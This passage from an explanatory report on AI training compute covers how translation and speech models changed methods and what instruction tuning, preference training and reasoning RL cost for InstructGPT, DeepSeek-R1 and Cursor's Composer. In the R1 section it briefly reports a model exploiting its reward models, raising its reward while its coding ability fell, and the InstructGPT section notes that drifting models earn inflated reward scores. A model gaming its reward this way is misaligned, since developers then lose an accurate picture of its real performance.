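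Discarding the old systems also wasted little compute. Building a phrase table is mostly counting, and Wu and colleagues named slow training as one of the weaknesses of neural translation compared with the old kind. B was probably small next to M in both fields, which made the old models easy to discard. These cases are therefore weak evidence of what developers would do if a new method made a frontier base model useless, because nobody in translation or speech was giving up a run that had taken months on tens of thousands of chips.

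### Why the old parameters were useless to the new method

An entry in a phrase table pairs two strings of words with a number, such as a probability of 0.7 that "la casa" translates as "the house". Only software that splits sentences into phrases and looks them up can use the entry. A neural translator has no single place to store it, because the information about each phrase is spread across millions of weights, each of which also helps translate thousands of other phrases.

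The densities in a speech recogniser were just as specific. Each bell curve described the frames of one state in one particular set of sound measurements. Mixtures of these curves work well only when the measurements are roughly independent of each other, so engineers had designed a set with that property, which discarded some information. Deep networks don't need independent measurements. On TIMIT, a small standard test, Hinton and colleagues report that the error rate on phones was 1.7 percentage points lower when the network received less processed measurements. The old densities would have been meaningless for these measurements, which suited the networks best.

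The two kinds of model also use their parameters differently. In a mixture, each bell curve accounts for a small share of the data, and the recogniser needs more curves where the data has a complicated shape. Hinton and colleagues give the example of points close to the surface of a sphere, which a suitable model can describe with a few numbers, while a mixture needs a very large number of curves. In a deep network, many of the weights are used on almost every frame, and no formula converts one kind of parameter into the other.

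The remaining option was to run the old system and train the new one on its outputs. Forced alignment did this, and researchers later developed the approach into teacher-student training. It also passes on the old system's mistakes, so a better recogniser produced better labels.

### Translation in 2025 and 2026

Translation has since changed method again, to pretrained language models. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on the field's main open competition, run by the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). The majority of the 36 submissions used language models, most commonly by fine-tuning one. The organizers added 24 general language models and online translation services, and had professional annotators mark errors in the translations for about half of the 30 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a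 general-purpose model, was the best system overall and won in 14 pairs. The human reference translations reached the top group in only six of 15 pairs. The best systems still struggled with non-standard spelling, specialist terms and grammatical gender.

Even the competition's restricted category allows entrants to start from someone else's pretrained model. Under the rules in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), a "constrained" entry may use only public data and models, may have at most 20 billion weights, and must release those weights.

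The organisers of WMT26 announced that the test texts would come with extra instructions on how to translate them, which suits instruction-tuned models (Kocmi, 2026, *WMT26 General MT shared task*). They also offered entrants a tutorial on fine-tuning Hunyuan, a language model from the Chinese company Tencent (WMT, 2026). In a companion contest on making translation models smaller, everyone in the constrained track had to start from the same language model, Google's Gemma 3 12B (Gowda, Gaido and colleagues, 2026, *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression*).

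The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* includes a range of methods. Yandex adapted a 235-billion-weight model and then trained an 8-billion-weight one on its output. Samsung combined several language models that work as agents. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, covered 23 language directions. Their software has a language model produce a series of candidate translations, each refining the last, and then has language models vote on the candidates two at a time. Most of the compute they use for translation goes into inference, with a model that someone else pretrained.

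Very small languages are the exception. One WMT26 entry for Northern Sámi, spoken in the far north of Scandinavia, relies on dictionaries and hand-written rules, a method older than phrase tables. Another team's paper, on Ligurian and Ladin, two minority languages of Italy, has "Learning the Limits of LLM Adaptation" in its title.

In this second change, the dedicated neural translators of 2016 contributed as little to today's language models as phrase tables had contributed to those translators. But translation now uses compute that developers spent for other purposes. Pretraining a large model only to match the translation quality of 2016 would have taken far more compute than Google's 10²⁰ FLOP, giving a carry-over ratio far below 1. Since the base model already exists, using it for translation requires no additional pretraining.

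The answer may be different for translation at 2025 quality. Koehn and Knowles found that neural systems trained only on parallel text translated very poorly with less than a few million words of it, and most of the world's languages don't have that much. No amount of compute spent on the new method alone would make up for the missing text. For those languages, a pretrained model may be a prerequisite for good machine translation, even though for French it began as a head start.

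### Speech in 2025 and 2026

Speech recognition has moved in the same direction, a little later. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compares nine open models and sorts them by how much knowledge of language they contain. The oldest type, wav2vec 2.0 with CTC, turns sound directly into characters and has no language model. The next, OpenAI's Whisper, has a decoder that learns a language model while training on 680,000 hours of transcribed speech. The five newest models, from Nvidia, IBM and the developers of Qwen, pass the sound into a language model pretrained on text.

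Developers usually build this last type by joining a pretrained speech encoder to a pretrained language model with a small trained connector, as *Phonemes vs. Projectors* (2026) describes. The language model may stay frozen or get only light adjustments. Nvidia's Canary-Qwen-2.5B is a clear case of weights carrying over. According to *Listen to the Latents* (2026), it joins the encoder of an earlier Nvidia recogniser, Canary, to a Qwen language model, and makes significantly fewer errors than Canary did. Half of the old recogniser was therefore reused after the change of method, whereas no part of a Gaussian mixture ever was.

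*Speech Encoder Fusion for LLM-based Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that a recogniser built on a language model often has trouble beating a dedicated one. In its Dutch experiments, a language-model system with several encoders only matched the best dedicated recogniser. When the system also received the dedicated recogniser's draft transcript, it clearly outperformed both that recogniser and a language model that only corrected text. The older system's output again improved the newer one, as forced alignment had in 2012, but this time during transcription as well as training.

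Drafts also help because a language model is slow when it writes its transcript one token at a time, and it can invent plausible words where the sound is unclear. *NLE* (2026) uses a CTC recogniser to produce a quick draft and a language model to edit the whole draft in parallel. *Pruned CTC for Memory-Efficient Large-Vocabulary ASR Training* (2026) applies CTC to the language model itself, so that it can transcribe without writing token by token. Developers adopted CTC to get rid of the old recogniser, and it has remained in use longer than the recognisers they first built with it.

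To estimate the compute required for a system like Canary-Qwen, a forecaster therefore has to add up the compute for the speech encoder, the language model, and the training that joined them. For a Gaussian-mixture recogniser in 2010, there was only one amount to count, and it was small enough to ignore.

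## Instruction tuning, preference training and reasoning RL: how each reuses the base model, and at what cost

Instruction tuning, preference training and reasoning RL all reuse the base model's weights, but the compute they need varies widely. OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022, needed less than 2% as much compute as its base model. DeepSeek's R1, from 2025, needed about 5% as many chip-hours as its base model. Cursor says 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5, from 2026, went to training after the base model.

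### Instruction tuning in InstructGPT

GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion weights, wrote fluent text, but often not what the user wanted. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced three more writing assignments instead of a story. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps.

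The first step was instruction tuning, for which OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to requests. Some requests came from users of OpenAI's test interface and the contractors wrote others, for about 13,000 training prompts in all. Training started from GPT-3's weights, used the same next-token penalty as pretraining, and went through the examples 16 times.

Thirteen thousand examples are far too few to teach a network English from random weights, however much compute is used, so this method needed a pretrained base model. Tuning also changed the model's behaviour well beyond the examples it was given. More than 96% of the data was in English, yet InstructGPT could follow instructions in French and answer questions about code. GPT-3 could already do both if a user worded the prompt carefully, which suggests that pretraining had supplied the ability and tuning made it easier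 to use. Ouyang and colleagues did not measure these behaviours systematically, so the evidence is a set of hand-picked prompts.

### Preference training in InstructGPT

For the second step, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, a network that scores answers as a contractor might. It started from an instruction-tuned model with 6 billion weights, a smaller relative of GPT-3, and replaced the final layer, which produces token probabilities, with an output of one number, r. The penalty for each pair was

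loss = −log σ(r₁ − r₂), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where r₁ is the score of the answer the contractor preferred and r₂ the score of the other. If the scores are 2 and 1, σ is 0.73 and the penalty is 0.31. If the reward model has them the wrong way round, the penalty is 1.31.

In the third step, the instruction-tuned model wrote answers to about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifted the weights towards answers with high scores. The quantity it maximised for an answer y to a prompt x was

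r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model in training gives the answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability the instruction-tuned model gave it. If an answer has become ten times as probable, the penalty lowers its reward by 2.3β. The penalty keeps the model close to the instruction-tuned model because reward models have flaws, and a model that drifts far enough will produce answers that the reward model scores too highly.

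Even so, this step weakened some abilities the model had gained in pretraining, and its scores on reading comprehension and French-to-English translation fell below GPT-3's. OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, but the model still scored below GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests.

The paper gives compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Instruction tuning at full size took 4.9, or 0.13% of that, and the preference-trained model took 60, or 1.6%. The comparison leaves out the pretraining of the smaller network that the reward model was built from.

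After this small amount of extra training, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the full GPT-3, which is over 100 times larger. So a little post-training did more than a large increase in size to improve contractors' ratings of answers to customer requests, though GPT-3 remained better at translating French.

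### Reasoning RL in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the first reasoning model with a detailed public recipe, in January 2025. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion of them for each token, a design called mixture of experts. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

DeepSeek first built an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1* that they skipped instruction tuning because human-written solutions might limit the methods a model would try. A fixed template told the model to reason first and then answer. Software gave a maths response a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the known one and 0 otherwise, and it checked code by running tests. An equally weighted reward covered the format, and no reward was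 given for the content of the reasoning.

DeepSeek's algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of G answers to a question q, and training maximises the average over questions of

(1/G) Σᵢ [min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βDᵢ]

with

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r) and ρᵢ = π(oᵢ|q) / π_old(oᵢ|q)

The advantage Aᵢ measures how the reward rᵢ for answer oᵢ compares with the rewards for the rest of its group. DeepSeek used groups of 16. If four answers are right and twelve are wrong, the mean reward without the format reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable.

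The ratio ρᵢ starts at 1 and measures how much the update has changed an answer's probability. The clip limits it to a range around 1, so that one lucky answer can't change the weights too much. The term Dᵢ penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, as the penalty in InstructGPT did. But DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps, so the model could move far over the whole run. PPO needs a value model, usually about as large as the model in training, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and compute.

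The formula shows why the base model's ability matters. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, every reward is the same, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that is right 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts. One that is right once in 10,000 attempts would get at least one right answer on only about one question in 600. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* explains that reinforcement learning works much better on a strong base because rewards are less rare at the start. Guo and colleagues add that V3-Base was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, so it could already write plausible solutions for the rewards to select from.

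V3-Base initially scored 15.6% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. After 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the resulting model, R1-Zero, scored 77.9%. DeepSeek-V3, which had the same base and conventional post-training, scored 39.2%. The pretraining text may have included some of the test questions, because it ran to July 2024, after the competition, and DeepSeek's filter for test questions could not catch paraphrases. But R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a 2024 Chinese olympiad held after the training text ended.

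### The pipeline of R1 itself

R1-Zero was hard to read and occasionally mixed Chinese and English in one solution, probably because V3-Base had trained mainly on those two languages. It was also weak outside checkable subjects. To make a usable product, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages:

1. Instruction tuning of V3-Base on a few thousand worked solutions, which people and another model had rewritten from R1-Zero's correct answers.
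2. Reinforcement learning with GRPO, as for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. Instruction tuning of V3-Base, from its original weights again, on about 800,000 examples, most of them solutions from the model that the first round of reinforcement learning had produced.
4. Reinforcement learning for 1,700 steps, with preference training on general requests in the last 400.

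DeepSeek kept the preference training short because the model began to exploit the reward models in longer runs. The reward rose while performance on programming problems fell.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | Following instructions, IF-Eval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 |
| After first instruction tuning | 59.0 | 71.7 |
| After first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 72.0 |
| After second instruction tuning | 78.1 | 78.1 |
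| R1 | 79.8 | 83.3 |

DeepSeek started both rounds of instruction tuning from V3-Base, so R1 contains none of the weight changes from R1-Zero's training or from the first round of reinforcement learning. That training affected R1 only through written examples, yet the AIME score still rose from 74.0% to 78.1% when DeepSeek went back to V3-Base's weights. Only the pretraining compute carried over to every stage as weights.

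### What R1 cost

In early 2025, before DeepSeek had published the cost of the reinforcement learning, Epoch AI estimated it at 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about $1 million. That was about 20% of the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train the base model. Epoch multiplied together the number of steps, questions per step, answers per question, tokens per answer and active weights, then multiplied the result by 8 FLOP. Four of the 8 were for generating each token, which takes twice the usual arithmetic because of V3's compute-heavy design for long texts, and the other four were for the weight update.

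Guo and colleagues later reported the compute used for R1's post-training in their supplement. R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. R1 took 41,000, and creating the instruction-tuning examples took 5,000. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the total of 147,000 chip-hours comes to $294,000. Epoch AI puts the base model's pretraining at 2.66 million chip-hours, or $5.3 million, and in a later article at about $6 million. R1's post-training therefore used about 5.5% as much chip time as pretraining its base model.

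The two estimates differ mainly because Epoch AI had to guess the number of answers. It took the figures from an earlier DeepSeek project and called them its biggest source of uncertainty.

| | Epoch AI's assumptions | DeepSeek's disclosed settings |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Tokens generated, at 4,000 per answer | 2.1 trillion | 21 billion |
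| FLOP | 6 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Share of the base's FLOP | about 20% | about 0.2% |

With the disclosed settings, Epoch AI's formula gives a hundredth of the FLOP it had estimated for R1-Zero. Yet the training cost $202,000, a fifth of the estimated $1 million, because DeepSeek's chips ran much further below their peak speed than Epoch AI had assumed. In 101,000 chip-hours at full speed, H800s could have performed about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, so R1-Zero's training got roughly 1% of their peak. Epoch AI had assumed about 23%, the same rate as in pretraining, and had dismissed 5% as unrealistically low. The calculation uses 4,000 tokens per answer, which Epoch AI read from a graph and which may be too low for the last part of the run, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length. But even an average of 10,000 tokens would leave the chips below 5% of their peak.

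The most likely reason is the wait for the longest answers. DeepSeek generated answers in batches of 8,192 and used each batch for 16 training steps, so the run had 650 batches, which took about 18 minutes each. At 50 tokens a second, the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to customers, an answer of the maximum 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes, and after the limit doubled it could take 22. The model generates each answer one token at a time, so adding chips doesn't make the longest one finish sooner, and the weights can't be updated until it finishes.

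R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 0.2% as many FLOP as its base model's pretraining, but nearly 4% as much chip time. Pretraining has no comparable gap because the whole text is available from the start, so the chips can process it in parallel. A FLOP count therefore understates what reinforcement learning costs a developer who rents chips.

Both the $1 million and the $294,000 leave out the cost of the base model R1 required. A newcomer who had to train its own base would have paid about $5.6 million for the base and R1 together. The two figures also exclude salaries and failed or exploratory runs, including DeepSeek's trials of the method on a 30-billion-weight model, which used other chips. Failed and exploratory runs can use more compute than the final run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* examined three AI companies, including MiniMax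 and Z.ai, and found that most of their research compute went to work other than final training runs.

### Reinforcement learning on another company's base

In 2025, Nvidia built Llama-Nemotron Ultra on Meta's open base model, Llama 3.1 405B. The reinforcement learning took 140,000 H100-hours, almost the same chip time as all of R1's post-training. Assuming the chips ran at 30% of their peak, Epoch AI estimates that this was about 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute Meta used to train the base model. If Nvidia's chips were idle as much as DeepSeek's, the true figure is far lower.

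According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor compared open base models on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, on coding knowledge and on their ability to keep track of a program's state. It also considered how much they would cost to run. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, a mixture of experts with 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for each token.

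Cursor then trained Composer 2 in two phases. The first continued pretraining on a large body of text, most of it code, and ended with a short round of instruction tuning. The second was reinforcement learning on software tasks in working copies of real codebases, where the model could edit files, run commands and search. The method resembles GRPO in that it compares several attempts at each task, but Cursor doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. When every attempt in a group is correct, that division turns trivial differences into large advantages.

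Training could change every weight in this phase, but each step changed them very little. Cursor sends only the differences to the machines that generate new attempts, and the differences compress to a few gigabytes. A full copy of the model is over 500 gigabytes, even at half a byte per weight.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 |
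| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 |

Cursor ran these tests itself. CursorBench comes from Cursor engineers' coding sessions, the kind of work the company trained the model for, so a large gain there is unsurprising. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of tasks from public software projects, Moonshot reports a score of 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 using Moonshot's own software around the model, so most of the gain on that test may come from Cursor's test setup.

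Several research groups have argued that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find. If so, the average score should rise during training while the best score from several attempts stays flat. Cursor found that both rose for Composer 2 on tasks it had held out of training. This is evidence against the strong form of the claim, but it isn't conclusive, because the starting model might have found the same solutions with many more attempts.

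In a separate experiment, Cursor gave a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, three amounts of continued pretraining, followed by identical reinforcement learning. Versions that predicted Cursor's code better before reinforcement learning earned higher reward after a fixed number of steps. The chess-playing language models showed a similar pattern.

Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi K2.5 weights. Cursor says that 85% of its compute "goes into additional training and RL". If the remaining 15% is Moonshot's pretraining, the later stages used nearly six times as much compute as the base model, whereas InstructGPT's used less than a fiftieth as much. The 85% includes continued pretraining as well as reinforcement learning, so the share for reinforcement learning alone is unknown. The figure would also mean different things in FLOP and in chip time, as R1-Zero shows, and Cursor has a reason to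 prefer the larger number because it is promoting its own work on someone else's model.

Taken at face value, the split changes which stage is worth improving. Suppose again that doubling the base's pretraining compute halves the later compute needed for the same result. For R1, with a base of 100 and later stages of 5.5, this would add 100 and save less than 3. For Composer 2.5, with a base of 15 and later stages of 85, the total would fall from 100 to 72.5. Cursor used 85 because it did not have to train the base, so under this assumption it would save compute by training a better base itself. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, using ten times as much total compute.

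## What happens when reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining

Composer 2.5 is an unusual case because Cursor built it on a base that another company had trained, but the largest developers, who train their own bases, have also been shifting compute toward reinforcement learning. In 2024 reinforcement learning took a tiny part of their compute, and by mid-2025 one of them, xAI, said it was using about as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning barely changed total training compute when its share was tiny, but it makes the total more than five times as large once the two stages are equal.

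### From o1 to Grok 4 and GPT-5

OpenAI released o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in late 2024 and o3 four months later. When it presented o3, it showed a graph of both models' scores on AIME, the competition DeepSeek also used, against training compute. The finished o3 used ten times as much compute as o1. Epoch AI argues that the graph covers only reinforcement learning, because the earliest version of o1 shown already scored about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be implausible if that were all its training compute.

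The graph shows only ratios, but the starting point was probably low. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning, and that raising that from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. In an extreme case, Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used about 460 million tokens, or 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.01% of the compute used to train its base model.

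Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, in The Information, reports that the company said it used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as for Grok 3. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord interprets a chart from the launch to mean that pretraining and reinforcement learning used about the same amount of compute.

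If xAI was counting chip time, pretraining and reinforcement learning were further apart in FLOP. In its study of research spending, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining and 5–20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, reinforcement learning uses half as many FLOP as pretraining in the same chip time.

OpenAI raised post-training's share of training compute partly by cutting pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, the first such drop between GPT generations. The estimate covers only the final training runs, but including experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, new reasoning methods let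 them cut pretraining compute tenfold and keep the same performance. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old kind. Post-training's share of the total rises from 1% to 9% with no increase in post-training spending.

The research firm SemiAnalysis claims in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from one base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains therefore came from post-training alone. Epoch AI thinks o3 may well have started from GPT-4.1 instead.

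The clearest disclosures of 2026 come from Cursor. It made Composer 1.5 by scaling reinforcement learning 20 times further on the same base model as Composer 1. Post-training then used more compute than pretraining the base model had. If nearly all of that post-training was reinforcement learning, Composer 1's reinforcement learning had used at least 5% as much compute as pretraining, and the twentyfold increase roughly doubled total training compute. Cursor calls the gains predictable, based on its own benchmark. OpenAI's chip count for GPT-6 Astra covers the whole run, so the split between stages is unknown.

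### The arithmetic of a tenfold rise

Let the base model's pretraining compute be 1 and the reinforcement learning compute be r. The total is 1 + r, and a tenfold rise in reinforcement learning compute multiplies it by (1 + 10r)/(1 + r). The last column below shows how long a budget growing fourfold a year takes to cover the increase.

| Reinforcement learning before the rise, as a share of pretraining | Total before | Total after | Total multiplied by | Budget growth needed |
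|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 | 3 weeks |
| 10% | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 | 5 months |
| 100% | 2 | 11 | 5.5 | 15 months |
| 1,000% | 11 | 101 | 9.2 | 19 months |

Ord uses the first row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3. A developer who increases reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months moves from the first row to the third in eight months. Ord estimates that by November 2025 developers had increased this compute about a million-fold since they began, while at most doubling the total cost of training. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, another million-fold increase would multiply the total cost by about 500,000.

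### What the extra compute buys

To judge how much a tenfold rise helps, Ord begins with two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. Both plot the AIME score against compute on a logarithmic scale that spans a factor of 100. One varies the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other varies the compute used for inference by letting the finished model write more reasoning before it answers.

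Over that hundredfold range, scaling inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while scaling reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The reinforcement learning line is about half as steep, so Ord estimates that reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten for the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute, compared with 100 times as much inference compute.

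That is a round number. A gain of 33 points per hundredfold implies about 4,300-fold for the full 60 points. OpenAI's graph for o3 covers a 10,000-fold range, over which the score rose from about 26% to 88%. That implies about 7,400-fold for the same 60 points.

Ord also compares how many tokens models need to reach the same score. o1 needed about three times as many as o3, which had ten times as much reinforcement learning. His rule predicts a factor of √10, or about 3.2. On two other tests, o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5. This supports the rule only if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, which Ord infers from the pattern itself.

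Ord cites two studies, one of them on board games, which both estimate that 100 times more training compute improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more inference. By his rule, matching 1,000 times more inference takes a million times more reinforcement learning. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had about 100 times the pretraining of the one before, so getting one generation's gain from reinforcement learning alone would take a million times as much of it. Ord calculates that to do this for Grok 4, xAI would have to replace every chip in its data centre with five data centres of the same size, then use five years of the world's electricity to train the model. He expected a further tenfold or hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning to bring one or two more jumps, after which gains would no longer be cheap.

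### Objections to the estimate

The data are limited. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord estimated slopes from a few points, on axes from which OpenAI had removed the numbers. Ord found a later version of the o1 graph with relative numbers, and it confirms the factor of 100. But both training curves come from one company and one mathematics competition.

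A better recipe can also change the slope. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 chip-hours to compare recipes, mostly on a model with 8 billion weights that learned to solve maths problems. They fitted the share of problems solved, R, to an S-shaped curve in compute C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. In the longest run, of 100,000 chip-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second. Using higher-precision arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Epoch AI points out that the best recipe in the comparison had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method behind R1. The runs were far smaller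 than OpenAI's, but they suggest that Ord may have measured early recipes, which OpenAI had little reason to refine while reinforcement learning used so little compute.

The same formula also limits how much one model can gain from more compute. With B = 1, the model has made half of its possible gain at C_mid, 91% at ten times that compute and 99% at a hundred times. Ord's straight lines come from the middle of such a curve. Past the middle, returns fall below even his estimate until the developer changes the training recipe, the problems or the base model.

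Part of Ord's explanation for the poor returns to reinforcement learning does not fit the flatter curve he found. He connects the poor returns to the small amount of information in a right-or-wrong reward, less than a ten-thousandth of what pretraining gets per FLOP. But a constant 10,000-fold disadvantage would shift the curve sideways on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. For the curve to flatten, something has to get worse as training goes on.

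Longer answers may partly explain the shallower slope for reinforcement learning. During R1-Zero's training, the average answer grew fairly steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, compute grows with the square of the steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. That alone would halve the slope. If reinforcement learning otherwise matched pretraining, a generation's worth of progress would then take 10,000 times the compute, a hundredth of Ord's estimate. Developers can also limit answer length, as Khatri and colleagues' recipe does by cutting off overlong reasoning.

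Epoch AI accepts that more inference is often the cheaper way to solve a task the model can already manage. But further reinforcement learning also lets a model do some tasks that the earlier version could not do with any amount of inference, and Ord's exchange rate has no meaning for those. Ord answers that the new abilities mostly come through longer reasoning, which users must pay for every time. Epoch AI thinks this expense is temporary, because the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the saving over those eight months was threefold.

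Analysts also disagree about how much of the gain comes from training rather than longer thinking. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models improved as much as they would have with about ten times as much pretraining, with a range from 1 to 100 times, though the improvement probably took less than 20% more compute. Comparing two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, it attributes the gain about equally to training and longer thinking. Ord plots Epoch AI's data and attributes by far the larger part to longer thinking. The newer Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as the older one even with extended thinking switched off, so some of the gain Epoch AI attributes to training probably also comes from longer output.

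### The best split between the stages

Ord's million-fold figure applies to a developer who scales reinforcement learning alone. A developer at parity would normally scale both stages, and his own exchange rates then give a milder result. They imply that a tenfold rise in pretraining is worth three times as much as a tenfold rise in reinforcement learning. Suppose, as a simplification, that the gains from the two stages add up:

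gain = 3 log₁₀ P + log₁₀ R

where P is the pretraining compute and R the reinforcement learning compute. For a fixed total, the gain is largest when R is a quarter of it, however big the total is. A tenfold larger budget, split the same way, adds 4 units, compared with 3 if the developer scaled pretraining alone and left reinforcement learning where it was. A developer who splits the compute evenly would need only about 14% more of it to match the best split, so parity is not a costly mistake even on Ord's figures.

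The chess experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* directly measured the best split between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million weights, the best share of FLOP for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. A formula fitted to several model sizes gives a share of about 20% for 50 million weights and 28% for 680 million. If chips run half as efficiently in reinforcement learning as in pretraining, 28% of the FLOP takes about 44% of the chip time, which is not far from what xAI described.

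The best split also depended on the test. When the model had 16 attempts at each puzzle and needed only one success, extra pretraining often helped more than extra reinforcement learning. The largest budget in the fitted formula was 10²¹ FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of a 2025 frontier run, so the percentages may not hold for commercial models.

In 2026 researchers still describe the field as young, though larger public studies may settle the question. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that the results of scaling depend on the match between the base model and the training problems, which makes a general law harder to find than in pretraining. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports regular power laws relating compute to the best model size and settings, and notes little earlier work on the question.

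Developers also have reasons to devote a larger share of training to reinforcement learning than such formulas give. Cursor did not have to pay for pretraining its base model. xAI used reinforcement learning to teach Grok 4 to run code and search the web, which are hard to learn from text alone.

### Epoch AI's forecast of convergence

In May 2025, when there was little public evidence beyond the step from o1 to o3, Epoch AI forecast that the compute used for reasoning training would probably catch up with that of the largest training runs by 2026. After that, it could grow only as fast as the compute for those runs, about fourfold a year. The forecast assumed a starting point near R1 and a tenfold rise every three to five months. With Epoch AI's figures at the time, 6 × 10²³ FLOP for R1 and 10²⁶ for the frontier, reasoning training catches up between January and August 2026.

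xAI claimed parity two months after the forecast, and with a base that was itself among the largest of its day. Composer 1.5 is weaker evidence, because Cursor passed the compute of its own base, which need not have been near the frontier. As for the biggest developers, Ord thought in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached parity but were probably not far off. Without a published split from them, the forecast looks about right and remains unconfirmed for the companies that matter most.

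The projection also started from Epoch AI's figure for R1's reinforcement learning compute, which was about a hundred times too high. Starting from the corrected figure and rising tenfold every four months, reinforcement learning would match pretraining compute in early 2027. xAI reported parity before then, so either the leading American companies had started well ahead of DeepSeek, or xAI was comparing chip time, by which R1-Zero's reinforcement learning had already reached nearly 4% of its base model's pretraining.

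In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that the fast phase could not last much more than a year and that OpenAI would return to larger training runs with GPT-6. OpenAI did so with GPT-6 Astra.

### How much of the bill the base still accounts for

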